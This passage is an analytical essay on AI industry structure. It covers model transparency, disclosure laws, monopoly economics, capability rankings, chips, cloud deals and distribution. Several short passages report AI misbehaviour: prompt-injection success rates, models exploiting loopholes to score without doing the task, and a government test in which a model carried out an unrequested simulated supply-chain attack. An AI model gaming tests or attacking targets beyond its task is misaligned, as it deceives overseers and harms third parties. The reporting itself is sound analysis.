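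IBM's score of 95 suggests that companies' secrecy is partly a choice, but IBM also had less to lose from disclosure. It disclosed that one of its Granite models cost about $10 million to build, which is little by frontier standards, and a rival would gain little from knowing how IBM built it.

### Whether closure makes models safer

Critics of closed models argue that nobody can trust a safety claim that outsiders cannot check. Chesterman and Loy think that universities increasingly struggle to examine, reproduce or contest the systems on which science depends. Wan and colleagues found that only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and published the results alongside the model, and only IBM did so in a way others could repeat. Five named the outside parties they hired to evaluate risks. None said how much of its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders cannot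 tell how much of a good score comes from memorization.

Open weights solve only part of this problem. The five open-weight developers in the index averaged 50, compared with 35 for the eight closed ones, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only about 30. A researcher with the weights can look for a hidden flaw in a model, but without the training data she often cannot find out how it got there.

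The argument for closed models is that they keep dangerous abilities behind safeguards. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning, and the developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban the people responsible and improve its filters. Anthropic extends this argument to distillation because it thinks a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's protections. That is plausible, but Anthropic also has commercial reasons to oppose distillation.

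Independent tests partly support this argument. The start-up Gray Swan tested models against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Open models were generally more vulnerable, according to UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*. Attackers had a 94.3% chance of compromising Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL within 15 attempts, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. A separate test measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did this often, but the closed models Grok 4.7 (50.9% of cases) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) did it even more.

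These tests show that outsiders can learn important things about closed models through an API. However, they measure models as shipped by developers with very different budgets. They do not show what happens when someone deliberately removes the safeguards, which is the main worry about open weights.

The benefit of keeping a model closed also depends on which open models are available. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, so keeping one model closed may only delay misuse. The delay can still help if defenders use it to fix flaws, as OpenAI's approved customers can with GPT-6 Cyber.

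The two sides are partly worried about different outsiders. Keeping a model closed limits criminals who would strip out its safeguards, but the developer can still give access to researchers who would test them. Developers already vet security customers and could vet researchers in the same way. The harder problem is that the company would be choosing its own examiners, and it has little reason to choose the most critical ones.

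### What disclosure laws require

Governments have begun to require some disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, but the public has no right to see these reports.

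The act lets a developer remove trade secrets from what it publishes, along with details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, but only the state could check whether the reason is good. Google's argument about compute figures would probably qualify.

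New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's act closely, with a similar exception for trade secrets, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

The European Union's AI Act covers many more developers because most of its duties for general-purpose models do not depend on revenue. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, which can be fairly general to protect trade secrets. They must also give regulators technical documentation on request, and officials must keep it confidential. The European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Wan and colleagues say the act requires little public disclosure from model developers, though they expect the data summaries to raise scores in the next index.

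### What embedded evaluators can see

An outside evaluator working inside a company could see more than any of these laws make public. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers bring in such evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

Britain's government-run AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). An ordinary subscriber could not have measured this rate, because the filters might have stopped the model first.

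The institute tested a nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator could also follow a model during training, read accident records, see how staff use unreleased models and find out whether managers overruled a safety team. Her contract will determine how much of this she sees and how freely she can publish, and a company that can end the arrangement has some influence over what she writes. If she finds a serious flaw but has to keep it confidential, the company can fix its own model, but rivals whose models have the same flaw won't learn about it.

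## Whether high development costs lead to monopoly in AI models

The terms a developer can impose depend on whether its customers can switch to a competitor. Frontier models have high upfront development costs, which limit how many sellers the market can support. Whether it can support only one depends on how fast it grows and how the sellers compete.

### How many sellers a market has room for

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into three parts: a one-time cost to train the general model, a smaller cost to adapt it to each area of use, and a small cost each time a customer uses it. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. That is $130 per customer with one million customers but $1.30 with 100 million, so the larger seller can charge much less and still make money. The developer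 can also spread the cost over several markets, because the same model can write code and plan holidays.

A standard model of competition can be used to calculate how many firms the market can support when development costs are high. Suppose n identical firms sell similar AI models. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total amount sold, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how quickly the price falls as sales grow. Each use costs the seller c, and each firm has already paid a fixed cost F.

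A firm that sells q units has to decide whether to sell one more. The extra unit earns it the margin, a − bQ − c, but also lowers the price by b on all the units it already sells. The firm stops expanding when the two effects are equal, so that a − bQ − c = bq. Since the firms are identical, Q = nq, and solving for q gives (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The margin is then (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying quantity by margin gives each firm's earnings before the fixed cost:

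(a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²)

New firms enter as long as this amount covers F. The table sets b = 1.

| Firms | Margin per use, if a − c = 100 | Each firm's earnings before F, if a − c = 100 | Each firm's earnings before F, if a − c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 1,111 | 4,444 |
| 3 | 25.0 | 625 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 278 | 1,111 |

If a − c is 100 and the fixed cost is 400, the market has room for four firms, which just break even. With five, each would earn only 278 before paying the fixed cost. If the fixed cost rises to 1,600, the market has room for only one firm, and the margin customers pay rises from 20 to 50. But if a − c also doubles to 200, the market has room for four firms again.

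Rearranging the formula shows why. The number of firms plus one equals the square root of the ratio of (a − c)²/b to the fixed cost F. The term (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market, which grows when customers will pay more (a higher a) or when there are more of them (a lower b). If the market and the fixed cost both quadruple, the number of firms stays the same. Because of the square root, the number of firms grows less than proportionally with the market. Going from four firms to nine would require the market to quadruple relative to the fixed cost.

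Adding firms can make society as a whole worse off, because each one pays the fixed cost again. With F at 400, buyers' gains and sellers' profits add up to 3,350 with one firm, 3,644 with two and 3,200 with four. Buyers still do far better with four firms, when they get the whole 3,200, than with one, when they get 1,250. In this example, the main objection to monopoly is that the seller keeps most of the gains.

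In the model, firms choose quantities, which suits an industry short of computing capacity. If firms with identical products competed on price instead, they would undercut one another until the price fell to c. No firm would then recover its fixed cost, so only one could survive. Tough price competition can therefore lead to more concentration later, and Korinek and Vipra thought in November 2024 that competition among the leaders was close to this. Many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the AI models. The products were also very similar. In blind comparisons, users preferred OpenAI's top model to the fourth-ranked one, from Anthropic, only about 58% of the time.

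### Whether the market grows as fast as the cost

Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether the cost of developing a leading model will rise faster than the profits developers expect from it. Costs are easier to measure. They cite an estimate that compute spending on frontier models roughly tripled every year for about 15 years. Growth has not slowed since. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though not all of this spending is a fixed cost.

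OpenAI, the company with the most customers, is the best test of whether revenue has kept up with research costs. Its revenue rose by about 250%, from about $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13 billion in 2025, according to press reports, while its audited research costs rose by 146%. This is limited evidence that the market is growing faster than costs, because some of OpenAI's growth may have come from winning rivals' customers, and its revenue still did not cover its research costs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

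In the model, a firm that cannot cover its fixed cost leaves the market. OpenAI stays because investors expect the market to grow much larger, so the number of frontier developers today depends on investors' expectations. If those expectations are wrong, several developers could run out of money at about the same time.

Korinek and Vipra describe how online platforms in the early 2000s went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses, followed by a shake-out that left one or a few dominant companies. They see early signs of the same process among AI developers in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. They think the rising cost of staying at the frontier was an important factor in these takeovers.

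### When firms raise the fixed cost themselves

So far F has been a given number, like the price of a factory, but in many industries firms choose it. The economist John Sutton made this point in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compared 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger national markets tended to be less concentrated for plain goods such as salt and sugar, but not for heavily advertised goods such as soft drinks and breakfast cereals. For advertised goods, a larger market made it worthwhile to spend more on advertising, and the extra spending kept newcomers out. Research that improves a product works in the same way.

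A version of Sutton's model shows how strong the effect can be. Buyers spend a fixed total, S, and choose the product with the most quality per dollar. With n equal firms, each earns S/n² before subtracting its fixed cost. Each firm also chooses its quality, and raising quality by 1% raises its fixed cost by β%.

A firm that improves its product by 1% while the others stand still increases its earnings by 2(n − 1)²/n per cent. It keeps improving until the last 1% costs as much as it brings in. Free entry means that earnings and fixed costs are equal, so the two percentages must be equal too:

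2(n − 1)²/n = β

The equation does not include the size of the market. If β is 4.5, there are four firms, and if β is about 2.7, there are three, whether buyers spend $1 billion or $100 billion. In the $100 billion market, each firm spends a hundred times as much on quality.

This fits the AI industry well. Developers have responded to a growing market by training more expensive models, so revenue growth may not make room for more of them. When extra spending buys large improvements, β is low and few firms survive. If returns to spending flattened out, β would rise and the market would have room for more firms, so a slowdown in AI progress could make the industry less concentrated. Nobody has a good estimate of β for AI, because quality has no natural unit in which to measure a 1% improvement.

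Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) adds that this escalation is weaker when buyers want different things. A company that doubles its spending on voice assistants will not win customers who need software to design proteins. The market for general-purpose language models seems more likely to become concentrated, since one training run improves coding, translation and research at once. Models for biology or robotics are more likely to remain in separate markets.

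### Whether success feeds on itself

The fixed-cost models treat firms as equals. The stronger argument for monopoly is that whichever firm gets ahead will find it easier to stay ahead. This argument has three main versions.

A leading developer can use its revenue to pay for the compute behind a better model, which could help it stay ahead. Investors weaken this advantage because they will fund a challenger before it has any revenue. SpaceXAI started in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok 2 ranked third on a leading user-preference test. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough. Grok 4 tied for the highest score on Epoch AI's capability index in July 2025, but the company's April 2026 model was about 12 points behind the leader.

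Usage also gives a developer data, because people correct a chatbot or flag bad answers and the developer uses this feedback in training. Search engines and social networks benefited from similar loops, and Korinek and Vipra think this one matters for AI models too, although user feedback is not the main source of improvement. They expect the direct benefit of having other users to be much weaker than on those platforms, since a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else joins. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that data can even help the firm that is behind if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Suppose each tenfold increase in data improves a model by the same amount. A leader with 100 million users then needs 900 million more for the next gain, while a rival with one million needs only nine million more.

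The third loop is specific to AI. Developers use their own models to do research, so the company with the best internal model may improve faster than the others. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling roughly every month. If such tools let the leader work 10% faster than a follower, its lead grows by a little over a month each year, or by six months if they let it work 50% faster.

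Korinek and Vipra think that this loop could eventually create a large monopoly, provided that further progress does not become harder too quickly. This argument deserves the most attention because it does not depend on customers. But a follower can usually buy access to the leader's public model or train on its answers by distillation, so the leader's advantage comes from the difference between the model it uses internally and the best one its rivals can get. A developer that kept its best model to itself for a year would gain much more than one that released it after a month.

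Customers' reluctance to switch can also protect a company that is no longer ahead. OpenAI had lost its clear technical lead by late 2024 but kept a large lead in users and revenue. Reluctance to switch is probably stronger among consumers than among software companies, because flat monthly subscriptions discourage people from trying several services, while businesses that reach models through an API can often switch by changing a small part of their software.

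### How often the capability lead has changed hands

Frequent changes in which AI model leads suggest that no developer is pulling away, as one should be if these loops were already strong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores on many tests of language models. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

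Those 17 changes appear to count models, and a company often replaces its own model at the top. The scores in Epoch AI's table suggest that OpenAI led almost continuously from GPT-5's release in August 2025 until June 2026. The exception was about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Claude Opus 4.6 beat every earlier model in February 2026, but OpenAI released a model the same day that scored slightly higher. The record can therefore change every seven weeks while one company stays ahead for most of a year.

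Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. ProPakistani reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place by one point, the first time an Anthropic model had led since 2024. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro now leads by 0.3 points. The table below gives each leading developer's best score as of mid-June 2026. Several have since released newer models.

| Developer | Best model | Released | Score | Uncertainty range | Weights |
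|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158.4–170.3 | Closed |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | 158.2–169.2 | Closed |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | 152.5–163.0 | Closed |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 151.1–162.4 | Closed |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | 150.8–160.4 | Closed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.7 | 149.0–159.7 | Open |
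| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | 148.6–158.0 | Open |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | 146.9–156.9 | Open |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 146.2–155.3 | Closed |

The top score rose by about 11 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, or 1.3 points a month. At that pace, Google was about five months behind the two leaders and SpaceXAI about nine. The ranges overlap so much that the order in the middle of the table could easily be different. The gap between the top two and everyone else is larger, though part of it reflects release dates, since Google's model was four months older than Anthropic's. With two companies close together and the others a few months behind, this looks more like a contest among a few firms than the start of a monopoly.

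Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit what a leading developer can charge. If it raised its prices sharply, it would lose the customers who could manage with a slightly older model hosted by another company. How much this limits the leader depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap of 8 points on its index. In October 2025, it estimated a lag of three months and about 7 points.

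Four months may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. At 1.3 points a month, an 8-point gap is about six months of progress. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in the table, scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after the closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level. The lag also differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven for a test of reasoning about furniture-assembly pictures.

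Developers can also inflate their scores by training on material that resembles public tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through third-party hosts, which may run them badly.

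A lag of about half a year seems a fair summary of these estimates. For a company that summarises documents, a model from half a year ago is probably good enough, so the leading developers have little power over it. A company that wants the best available model for programming or security analysis has only two or three suppliers to choose from. The leading developers could therefore have market power at the top of the market while the rest stays competitive.

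### What falling prices show

The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen quickly. Korinek and Vipra report that within 20 months of GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text with its flagship model by 92%, while making the model better and three times as fast. The price of running a model as good as the older GPT-3.5 fell even more steeply, from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, according to the 2025 edition of Stanford HAI's index.

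Customers gain from lower prices whatever the cause, but falling prices are weak evidence of competition, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. In the model above, the price is (a + nc)/(n + 1). When the cost per use falls by $10, a monopolist lowers its price by $5 and four competing firms lower theirs by $8. The margin between price and running cost is a better measure of competition. If margins on the newest models stayed thin while costs fell, that would suggest the developers were competing. Developers publish few figures that would let an outsider calculate the margin on a single model.

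### Revenue, usage and a rough concentration index

The AI industry looks more concentrated when measured by revenue than by number of developers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The same companies were perhaps half a year behind in capability.

A rough Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for revenue requires every seller's share, and nobody publishes comparable figures for companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, which sell AI as part of other products. But the market would count as highly concentrated if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 60% of revenue. An even split between them would give the lowest possible index, 30² + 30² = 1,800, which is the threshold American regulators use, and an uneven split or any other seller would raise it. Their joint share would fall below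 60% only if all other sellers together earned more than two-thirds as much as the two combined. The six Chinese companies earn a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google, Microsoft and everyone else would have to earn more than about 57% as much.

The choice of what to count can matter as much as the shares. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path?*, which takes Mozilla's side in the debate over open models, repeats Mozilla's estimate that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about 4% of the revenue. The table uses that estimate and two others to show how much the index changes.

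| What is counted | Shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI at the end of 2023, by seller | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30%, Google 7% | At least 2,470 |
| The same spending, by maker of the model | OpenAI 69%, Google 7% | At least 4,810 |
| AI revenue in 2026 of OpenAI, Anthropic and the six Chinese companies only | An even split between the first two | About 4,150 |
| Illustration: revenue, with three equal closed developers and six equal open ones | 96% closed, 4% open | About 3,070 |
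| Illustration: usage, with the same nine developers | 67% closed, 33% open | About 1,670 |

The first two rows use 2023 shares that Korinek and Vipra cite. One of them counts Microsoft and OpenAI as a single supplier because Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and this nearly doubles the index. The last two rows describe the same nine hypothetical companies, whose market is highly concentrated by revenue but just below that threshold by usage. Real shares are less equal, so a true index of usage would probably be higher.

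Revenue is a better measure of who can afford the next training run, while usage is a better measure of how many customers have already found an alternative. How the market is defined also matters. Gans, in *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, separates the markets for training data, for the data that a model works on, and for the predictions it produces. A company could dominate one of these without dominating the others.

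### What economists expect

Economists who have studied AI models disagree more about which market forces will prevail than about what those forces are. Korinek and Vipra see a plausible route to monopoly but do not claim that the industry is on it. Their experience is a reason to be cautious about forecasts. The first draft of their paper, in September 2023, accurately described a market in which one model had a large lead, but a forecast that the lead would last would have failed within 14 months. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outranked the original GPT-4.

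*Old Moats for New Models* (Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, 2025) is more pessimistic. It does not expect patents or secrecy to keep rivals out for long, since staff take knowledge with them when they change companies. It still expects a highly concentrated market, because large companies control the other things a model maker needs: computing infrastructure, the ability to serve a model to many users, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and the improvement that comes from having users. Newcomers would mostly build applications on top of a few companies' models, as app makers do on smartphones. The paper also warns that strict safety rules could strengthen incumbents, which can spread the cost of compliance over more customers.

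The pessimists were answering an earlier, more optimistic view from a Google employee's leaked 2023 memo, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". The memo predicted that open-source developers would overtake the large laboratories because adapting open models was becoming cheap. Neither side has been proved right so far. Open models have stayed behind, as Azoulay and colleagues would expect, but several newcomers compete in foundation models, where his group expected little room for them. Some of the barriers they listed also look weaker than others in hindsight. Compute is a serious barrier, but outside groups such as Epoch AI now run many of the benchmarks.

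Azoulay and colleagues thought the best hope for open competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals. They had Meta in mind but doubted that it would keep doing this. In April 2026, Meta's leading model, Muse Spark, was available only as a service. Chinese developers have since become the main suppliers of strong open-weight models. This preserves some competition, but that competition now depends on companies that could also stop releasing open models and on governments that may restrict those models.

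Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, analyze what would happen to a country that had to buy its AI from a foreign company with market power. They do not predict how concentrated the industry will be. In their model, the supplier can charge a fee for each use and a fixed fee for access. The usage fee raises the cost of everything that businesses make with AI, while the access fee raises the fixed cost of entering a market. If the access fee doubles that fixed cost, each firm needs twice the sales to break even, and the same customer spending supports half as many firms.

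The supplier sets the usage fee as high as it can without making businesses hire people again. That limit is lower when displaced workers have poor alternatives, because they are cheap to rehire. Athey and Scott Morton describe a possible "double harm" in which workers lose wages when cheap AI replaces them, then lose again when its price rises and the goods they buy cost more. They argue for regulating both of the supplier's fees, because capping only one would lead the supplier to raise the other and would not help much.

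The result depends on profits going abroad, which fits a country that imports all its AI much better than the United States, where some of the profits return as wages, taxes and dividends. The analysis also compares a supplier with market power to a competitive one, and today's industry is somewhere in between. The work matters to the monopoly argument mainly because it shows that the harm does not require a single seller, since two or three suppliers that each charged well above cost would cause some of the same damage.

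### How to tell whether the market is tipping

A market tips when one firm's advantage begins to reinforce itself and rivals can no longer catch up. Short-lived leads and high revenue shares are common in young industries, so only a combination of changes would show that the AI market was tipping.

The clearest technical sign of a move toward monopoly would be one company leading for more than a year by a margin larger than the uncertainty in the scores. Another would be open-weight models falling further behind. The increase in their lag from three months to four is too small to count, but a lag of a year or more would mean that customers had lost much of the alternative these models provide. If the research loop were responsible, each generation of the leader's models should also outperform its rivals' by more than the last did.

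Revenue shares are most informative about market power just after a new company takes the capability lead. If customers moved to the new leader within a few months, a large share would mean only that a company had a good product at the time. If the old leader kept its customers and its prices despite a weaker model, it would have the kind of market power that tipping creates. Prices alone could mislead because, with demand for tokens growing faster than supply, a shortage might lead every developer to raise prices in the same year without any of them gaining on the others. A dominant firm, by contrast, would raise its margin while its rivals' margins stayed thin.

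If a monopoly were forming, rivals and investors would probably change their behaviour before prices changed. Developers would stop training frontier models and build on the leader's instead, or accept deals like Inflection's, and investors would stop funding challengers. Several such exits within a year, with no new entrants, would be much stronger evidence of monopoly than a single exit, which is normal in a young industry.

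Monopoly would be hardest to detect if it arose from a developer using its models to speed up its own research, because the developer could keep its best model for internal use. Published rankings mostly cover released models, so the leader might appear to be a few weeks ahead when its internal lead was much longer. The useful evidence would then be internal company data on how much faster researchers work with the unreleased model than with the best one on sale, and how long the company waits before selling the models it uses.

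## Control of chips, cloud services and distribution

A company can take a large share of what customers spend on AI without owning a leading model if it controls chips, cloud services, or the phones and office software through which they reach AI. If it also sells models, it may gain by making its rivals' products worse or more expensive. Competition among models, which still looks fairly strong, would not prevent this.

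### Chip manufacture

Nvidia, AMD and Google design AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones, so a developer that switches from Nvidia to a rival chip usually still depends on the same factories in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel also make advanced chips, but neither has won much of this business.

TSMC's power comes from deciding which customers get its limited capacity. A new factory takes years to build, so TSMC cannot expand quickly when demand jumps. Chip designers reserve capacity far in advance, and one that can pay early for most of next year's output leaves less for everyone else, even if it doesn't intend to exclude them. A start-up with a better design could fail because it cannot get its chip made.

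TSMC has little reason to favour one designer, because it sells no chips of its own and benefits from having many customers bid for its capacity. It is more likely to use its position to raise prices than to shut anyone out. The larger danger is probably a war or blockade that stops production, and competition law can do little about that.

### Chip design

Nvidia has the biggest share of the market for AI chips, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Part of its strength is software. Developers program its chips through CUDA, a platform that works only with Nvidia hardware and had about four million users in 2023 by Nvidia's estimate, according to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). A company that changes chips has to adapt and retest its code, so a rival chip that is 10% cheaper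 may not be worth the trouble. Open-source tools such as Triton, which OpenAI first released, reduce this work but do not eliminate it.

The shortage of AI chips may give Nvidia another advantage. The Department of Justice has explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers*. In 2025, Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a chip start-up, and hired its engineers.

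Suppose a data centre can buy networking equipment from Nvidia for $120 million or equally good equipment from a rival for $100 million. If choosing Nvidia also brings 2,500 extra AI chips this year, each worth $10,000 in profit, the data centre gains $25 million and pays only $20 million more. The rival, which has no scarce AI chips to offer, would have to cut its price below $95 million to win the sale. The DOJ has not said that Nvidia did this, and Nvidia declined to comment.

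Nvidia's largest customers can resist such pressure better than small ones. Five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design their own chips. But the FTC noted in January 2025 that outsiders could use those chips only by renting them through their designers' clouds. A university that wanted to own its machines and avoid Nvidia therefore had far fewer options than Google did.

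### The terms of a cloud partnership

FTC staff studied three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. They used documents up to September 2024 that the agency had required the companies to provide. The published report leaves out many details to protect trade secrets and does not always identify which partnership a term belongs to. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

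Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was the largest, with $13.75 billion invested since 2019. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion. In return for its investment, Microsoft had a right to a share of OpenAI's revenue and to part of its profits, up to a reported $92 billion. It also had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024.

The partnerships also required the developers to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud, an arrangement the FTC calls circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion and the developer must spend $8 billion of it on cloud services that cost the company $5 billion to provide. The company makes a $3 billion profit on those services, so it has in effect paid $7 billion for a $10 billion stake. An investor without a cloud business would pay the full $10 billion and could easily be outbid. OpenAI's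 research payments to Microsoft in 2025 alone came to about 77% of Microsoft's $13.75 billion investment.

Such a deal could harm competition in at least two markets. A cloud company short of chips might serve its partner first and leave other developers waiting, and a cloud company without a partner might have no leading model to sell. The FTC's staff also worried that cloud companies could use what they learn about a partner's models, finances and customers to build competing products. The staff presented these as risks to watch, not findings. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), issued days before Ferguson became FTC chairman, supported only part of the report.

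The partnerships also helped competition by giving OpenAI and Anthropic discounted computing that they could hardly have afforded otherwise. Without it, Google might have faced weaker challengers.

### How the deals have changed

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, and the two companies have loosened the arrangement in several steps since.

| Term | Around January 2025 | After the agreements of October 2025 and April 2026 |
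|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | A capped share of profits | About 27% of OpenAI's shares when OpenAI restructured |
| Compute commitment | A large part of the partner's investment, on the FTC's general description | A further $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share, reportedly 20% | Payments continue until 2030, up to a cap |
| Buying compute | Microsoft could match any rival's offer of new capacity | OpenAI can buy from anyone |
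| Selling OpenAI's models | Only Microsoft's cloud could resell access to them | Any cloud company can |

OpenAI is now free to change suppliers, but it has also promised to pay Microsoft far more than Microsoft invested in it. A commitment of that size can tie a developer to a supplier almost as firmly as an exclusivity clause.

Anthropic now rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia have now all invested in both leading independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

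This makes it less likely that one cloud company will gain exclusive access to a leading model. But when a company has stakes in two rivals and one takes customers from the other, its gain on the first stake is partly offset by its loss on the second. The stakes are minority holdings, so this probably has little effect on prices today. It would matter more if the investors gained a say in how the developers compete.

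### The cost of leaving a cloud

Cloud companies also have power over ordinary customers. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, found that Amazon and Microsoft each had up to 40% of the British cloud market and that customers very rarely switched, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026). Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* puts Google's share at 10%. If Amazon and Microsoft had 40% each, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would be at least 3,300. Even at 30% each it would be at least 1,900, above the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

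Switching cloud providers is difficult partly because each provider's services work differently and customers build their software around them. Providers also charge egress fees for moving data out. Microsoft's licences make programs such as Windows Server more expensive or harder to run on a competitor's cloud.

These costs could limit a customer's choice of AI model. A hospital that stores its records on one cloud will find it easier to use a model sold there than to send the records elsewhere. This matters little while each large cloud sells several good models, but it would matter a lot if one of those clouds stopped selling its rivals' models.

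The inquiry group wanted the CMA to consider special rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but in March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to open cases for the time being. The two companies had promised to cut egress fees and make their clouds work together better, and the CMA reported in October that both were taking material steps. Microsoft argued that the market "remains intensely competitive", pointing to investment by Google and Oracle, according to City AM's *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft amid cloud contract crackdown*.

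### Search, phones and office software

Default placement can exclude rivals even when users are free to choose them. Most people use whatever their phone or browser offers first, so the company that controls the default can direct millions of users to one service. The best evidence comes from search, where an American judge, Amit Mehta, found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly through contracts that paid Apple and others to make Google the default.

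His September 2025 remedy also covered AI, barring Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini app but allowing it to keep paying for placement. Both sides have appealed. The finding is about search, but Google could have used the same sort of contract to promote its chatbot.

Bundling puts rivals at a disadvantage on price. If an office already pays for a software package that includes Microsoft's Copilot assistant, a competing assistant at $20 a month per person must be worth $20 more than Copilot, which is much harder than just being better. If Microsoft raises the price of the package by $10 to cover Copilot, a customer who keeps the package and chooses the rival pays for both assistants.

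Microsoft's business software has around 20 million monthly users in Britain, according to the CMA, which wants to know whether other AI suppliers can compete with Copilot on equal terms. Bundling can save customers money and trouble, so a regulator has to weigh these benefits against the loss of rivals. Bundling does not guarantee success, since ChatGPT became the most popular chatbot without a phone, browser or office suite to distribute it through.

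### Why personal agents may be harder to leave

A chatbot answers questions, whereas a personal agent buys things, sends emails and makes reservations for its user. Von Thun, a director at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that agents could protect developers from competition now that models are increasingly interchangeable. An agent that has its user's preferences and can act through her bank, calendar and email is much harder to replace than a chatbot.

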